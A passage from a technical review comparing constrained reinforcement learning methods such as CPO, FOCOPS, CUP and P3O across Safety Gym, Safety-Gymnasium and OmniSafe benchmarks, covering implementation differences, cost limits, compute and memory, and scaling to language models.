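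Differences in code probably explain CPO's low score. Yang and colleagues took CPO and the two Lagrangian methods from the code released with Safety Gym in 2019, while the FOCOPS team wrote its own version of CPO. Ji, Zhang and colleagues later ran several versions of each method side by side in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). The table gives each version's reward on their Humanoid task as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's and, in brackets, its cost as a multiple of the limit. SafePO is their own library.

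| Method | SafePO | 2019 Safety Gym code | Another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.71 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.19) | 0.36 (0.83) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 (2.38) | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.71 (0.79) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.07 (0.09) | – |
| FOCOPS | 0.71 (0.93) | – | 0.73 (0.43) |

All three methods failed with the 2019 code, regardless of how each handled the constraint. In the CUP paper, the same methods scored between 308 and 327.

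This doesn't explain the 543 for FOCOPS, because Yang and colleagues ran the original FOCOPS code, the version that scored 0.73 in the table. The two papers also list the same network size, policy learning rate, $\lambda$ and KL limit for FOCOPS. The original experiments normalized the robot's observations and gradually lowered most of the learning rates to zero. A change in either might explain the result, but that is a guess.

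The training setup in the FOCOPS paper seems to have suited Humanoid unusually well. In the paper's sensitivity tests, FOCOPS earned 87% of PPO's reward after a million steps. If FOCOPS's reward of 4530 comes from the same setting, PPO earned about 5200, nearly five times what OmniSafe's PPO earned in the same number of steps.

Later results don't resolve the disagreement. Wizwand's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning on Humanoid*, a web page that collects scores, lists a set from December 2025 with a cost limit of 20, in which FOCOPS scored 1734, P3O 1669, CPO 1465 and PPO-Lagrangian 1431. FOCOPS was also ahead of CPO in both original papers, but the two tied in SafePO, and CPO was ahead in the CSPO retests.

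### The circle task

Both teams trained for ten million steps on the circle task, so training length can't explain that gap either. Every method they both tested scored lower in the P3O paper. CPO fell from 391 to 214, PPO-Lagrangian from 637 to 190, and FOCOPS from 966 to 232. This suggests a shared cause, such as the simulator or the 2019 Safety Gym code that the P3O team used to rebuild FOCOPS.

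FOCOPS lost the most, however, and its settings may be part of the reason.

| Setting for FOCOPS | Zhang and colleagues, FOCOPS paper | Zhang and colleagues, P3O paper |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| $\lambda$ | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| KL limit | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Steps per batch | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Units in each hidden layer | 64 | 255 |
| Starting cost multiplier | 0 | 1 |

The P3O team used the $\lambda$ that the FOCOPS team had chosen for robots with a speed limit, not for the circle task. FOCOPS's lead over CPO shrank from 147% to 8%.

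The cost formulas also differ. The formula in the FOCOPS paper penalizes the robot for leaving the safe strip on either side, while the one printed in the P3O paper penalizes it for leaving on only one side. A one-sided cost would make the task easier, so it can't explain lower scores.

Training length more plausibly explains the difference on the humanoid circle task. FOCOPS reached a reward of 1106 after ten million steps in its own paper and 713 after 2.5 million steps in the CUP paper.

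### Safety-Gymnasium's 26 tasks

A benchmark avoids some of these problems by running every method in one library on the same tasks. But the two main benchmarks, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, are not fully independent, because Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai and Yaodong Yang co-wrote both of them and the CUP paper.

Safety-Gymnasium also rebuilds the Safety Gym environments on a current version of the physics engine and adjusts the point robot and the car to stop them from oscillating. Scores from older papers are therefore not directly comparable with its scores, even on tasks with the same name.

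The speed-limit tasks changed as well. In the FOCOPS paper, the cost is the robot's speed summed over time. In the newer version, each step above a set speed adds 1 to the cost, so a limit of 25 allows 25 such steps per episode.

The main comparison covers six speed-limit tasks and 20 navigation tasks, in which five kinds of robot circle, reach goals, push boxes or press buttons. It doesn't include P3O or CRPO. Gu et al. and Jain et al. tested CRPO, but each group was proposing a competing method. The table below summarizes the published scores. Rewards are fractions of unconstrained PPO's, and the last column gives the highest cost on any task as a multiple of the limit.

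| Method | Speed, mean reward | Speed, within limit | Navigation, median reward | Navigation, within limit | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.54 | 6 of 6 | 0.57 | 8 of 20 | 4.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 4 of 6 | 0.66 | 8 of 20 | 2.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.55 | 5 of 6 | 0.26 | 14 of 20 | 2.6 |
| FOCOPS | 0.55 | 5 of 6 | 0.30 | 7 of 20 | 4.5 |
| CUP | 0.57 | 6 of 6 | 0.25 | 11 of 20 | 5.5 |

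The methods perform almost the same on the speed-limit tasks. This casts doubt on the claims of higher reward in the FOCOPS and CUP papers, which rely heavily on such tasks.

In navigation, the methods' results differ mostly by policy optimizer, which seems to matter at least as much as how a method handles the constraint. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian use the same kind of multiplier, but TRPO-Lagrangian's results are much closer to CPO's than to PPO-Lagrangian's. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both take second-order steps. They earn about twice as much reward as the first-order methods, and each exceeds the limit on 12 of the 20 tasks.

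CPO can earn more reward than PPO-Lagrangian even when it stays within the cost limit. Both methods stayed within the limit on six navigation tasks, and CPO earned more on four of them. When the dog-like robot pushed a box, for example, CPO earned 0.46 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.09, and neither incurred any cost.

The reference scores should be read with some caution, because CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian got about 1.7 times as much reward as unconstrained PPO on the circle tasks for the point robot and the car. A constraint can't raise the best possible reward, so PPO must have been far from optimal on those tasks, and the other PPO-based methods may have been too.

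The choice of FOCOPS implementation also matters in navigation. On the car's button task, the original code earned a reward of 0.53 with a cost six times the limit, while SafePO's version earned 0.04 with a cost 1.2 times the limit. The original code exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks in that comparison but stayed within it on all six speed tasks.

Ji and colleagues also found that, during training, PPO-Lagrangian spent more time than CPO both far above and far below the cost limit. Adding the two terms that Stooke and colleagues proposed for the multiplier reduced the time spent far above the limit.

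In another test, several agents each controlled some of the joints of one robot. The multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on all seven tasks in the published table. The multi-agent version of CPO exceeded it on four, by 3% to 30%, although CPO had stayed within the limit on the single-agent speed tasks.

### OmniSafe's 14 tasks

The OmniSafe benchmark trained each method for ten million steps with a cost limit of 25. Its results for the constrained methods differ from those in Safety-Gymnasium, but its unconstrained PPO costs on the six speed tasks match to the last printed digit, so the two benchmarks probably share those PPO runs.

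On the speed tasks, CUP stayed within the limit every time, and PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS exceeded it only on Swimmer. P3O averaged a cost of 126 on Humanoid, five times the limit.

The eight navigation tasks were much harder. They use the point robot and the car, with goals or buttons at two levels of difficulty.

| Method | Average cost over eight tasks | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained PPO | 184.1 | 0 |
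| PPO-Lagrangian | 32.6 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 33.7 | 1 |
| CPO | 40.1 | 0 |
| P3O | 50.3 | 0 |
| CUP | 78.6 | 1 |

Every method greatly reduced the cost, but none reliably met the limit. CUP did worst, so its authors' involvement in the benchmark did not obviously favor it. CUP's cost was 103 on the easier of the car's two button tasks, whereas the CUP paper had reported 29 on the older version of that task.

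P3O, by contrast, learned almost nothing useful. Its reward was between −2.1 and 1.6 on all eight tasks, while unconstrained PPO earned between 17 and 34. OmniSafe's version of P3O lacks a factor, and this omission would suppress the reward in this way, so these results are weak evidence against the published method.

The averages are also noisy. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on the easier point-robot goal task was 25.8, with a standard deviation of 35. If those figures come from ten test episodes, the standard error is about 11, which is too large to tell whether the policy meets a limit of 25.

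### Time and memory

With the settings in the FOCOPS paper, each CPO update takes up to about 42 gradient passes over the whole batch, plus up to ten line search checks that each take less computation. CPO solves two systems of equations with up to ten conjugate gradient steps each. Every step multiplies the Fisher matrix by a vector, which takes about as much computation as two gradient passes. The gradients of reward and cost add the last two passes.

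FOCOPS makes at most ten passes over the same data, which takes about a quarter of the arithmetic CPO needs, but it splits them into 320 small steps, compared with CPO's 42 large ones. In a tiny network, each step takes about the same time however little data it uses, so the 320 small steps can take longer. This would explain why FOCOPS was slightly slower than CPO in the FOCOPS paper's tests. In a large network, the arithmetic takes most of the time, so FOCOPS should be faster.

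CPO also spends part of its running time training its value networks, which doesn't involve second derivatives. In the same settings, it trains them for 80 rounds per update, compared with at most ten passes for FOCOPS. Neither count includes running the simulator, which can take longer than all the learning.

CPO never stores the Fisher matrix, so switching to a first-order method saves less memory than the matrix would take up. CPO's conjugate gradient method keeps about four vectors with one entry per parameter, while Adam, the usual first-order optimizer, keeps two. For a model with seven billion parameters, each vector takes 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so conjugate gradient needs about 112 gigabytes and Adam needs 56. CPO also has to hold the intermediate results of differentiating twice, which makes its total memory requirement large but not impossible to meet.

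### From robots to models with billions of parameters

The networks in the robot tests are very small. On the circle task, the FOCOPS policy has about 12,000 weights and the P3O policy about 96,000. A language model with seven billion parameters is nearly 600,000 times the size of the FOCOPS policy.

The larger models described earlier were all trained with clipped objectives. They include the seven-billion-parameter models trained with Safe RLHF and Constrained GRPO, and the three-billion-parameter driving model. They were not compared with models trained by CPO, FOCOPS or CUP, so these results can't show whether the rankings from robot tests hold at that size.

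FOCOPS and CUP may be less convenient for language models because they need the KL divergence between whole policies. For a robot's Gaussian policy, a formula gives the divergence from a few means and standard deviations. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, computing it exactly over a 500-token answer requires 16 million of the old policy's probabilities, while clipping requires only the 500 for the tokens in the answer. Those 500 can also be used to estimate the divergence, but the estimate is noisy.

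Average cost is easier to estimate when training language models because each batch can contain many more complete episodes. In the FOCOPS speed tests, a batch of 2,048 steps held about two full-length episodes, so each multiplier update relied on very few samples of total cost. A batch of 512 answers contains 512 complete episodes. If costs varied equally between episodes in both settings, the standard error of the average would be about one-sixteenth as large. However, a larger batch does not reduce the bias of a learned cost model.
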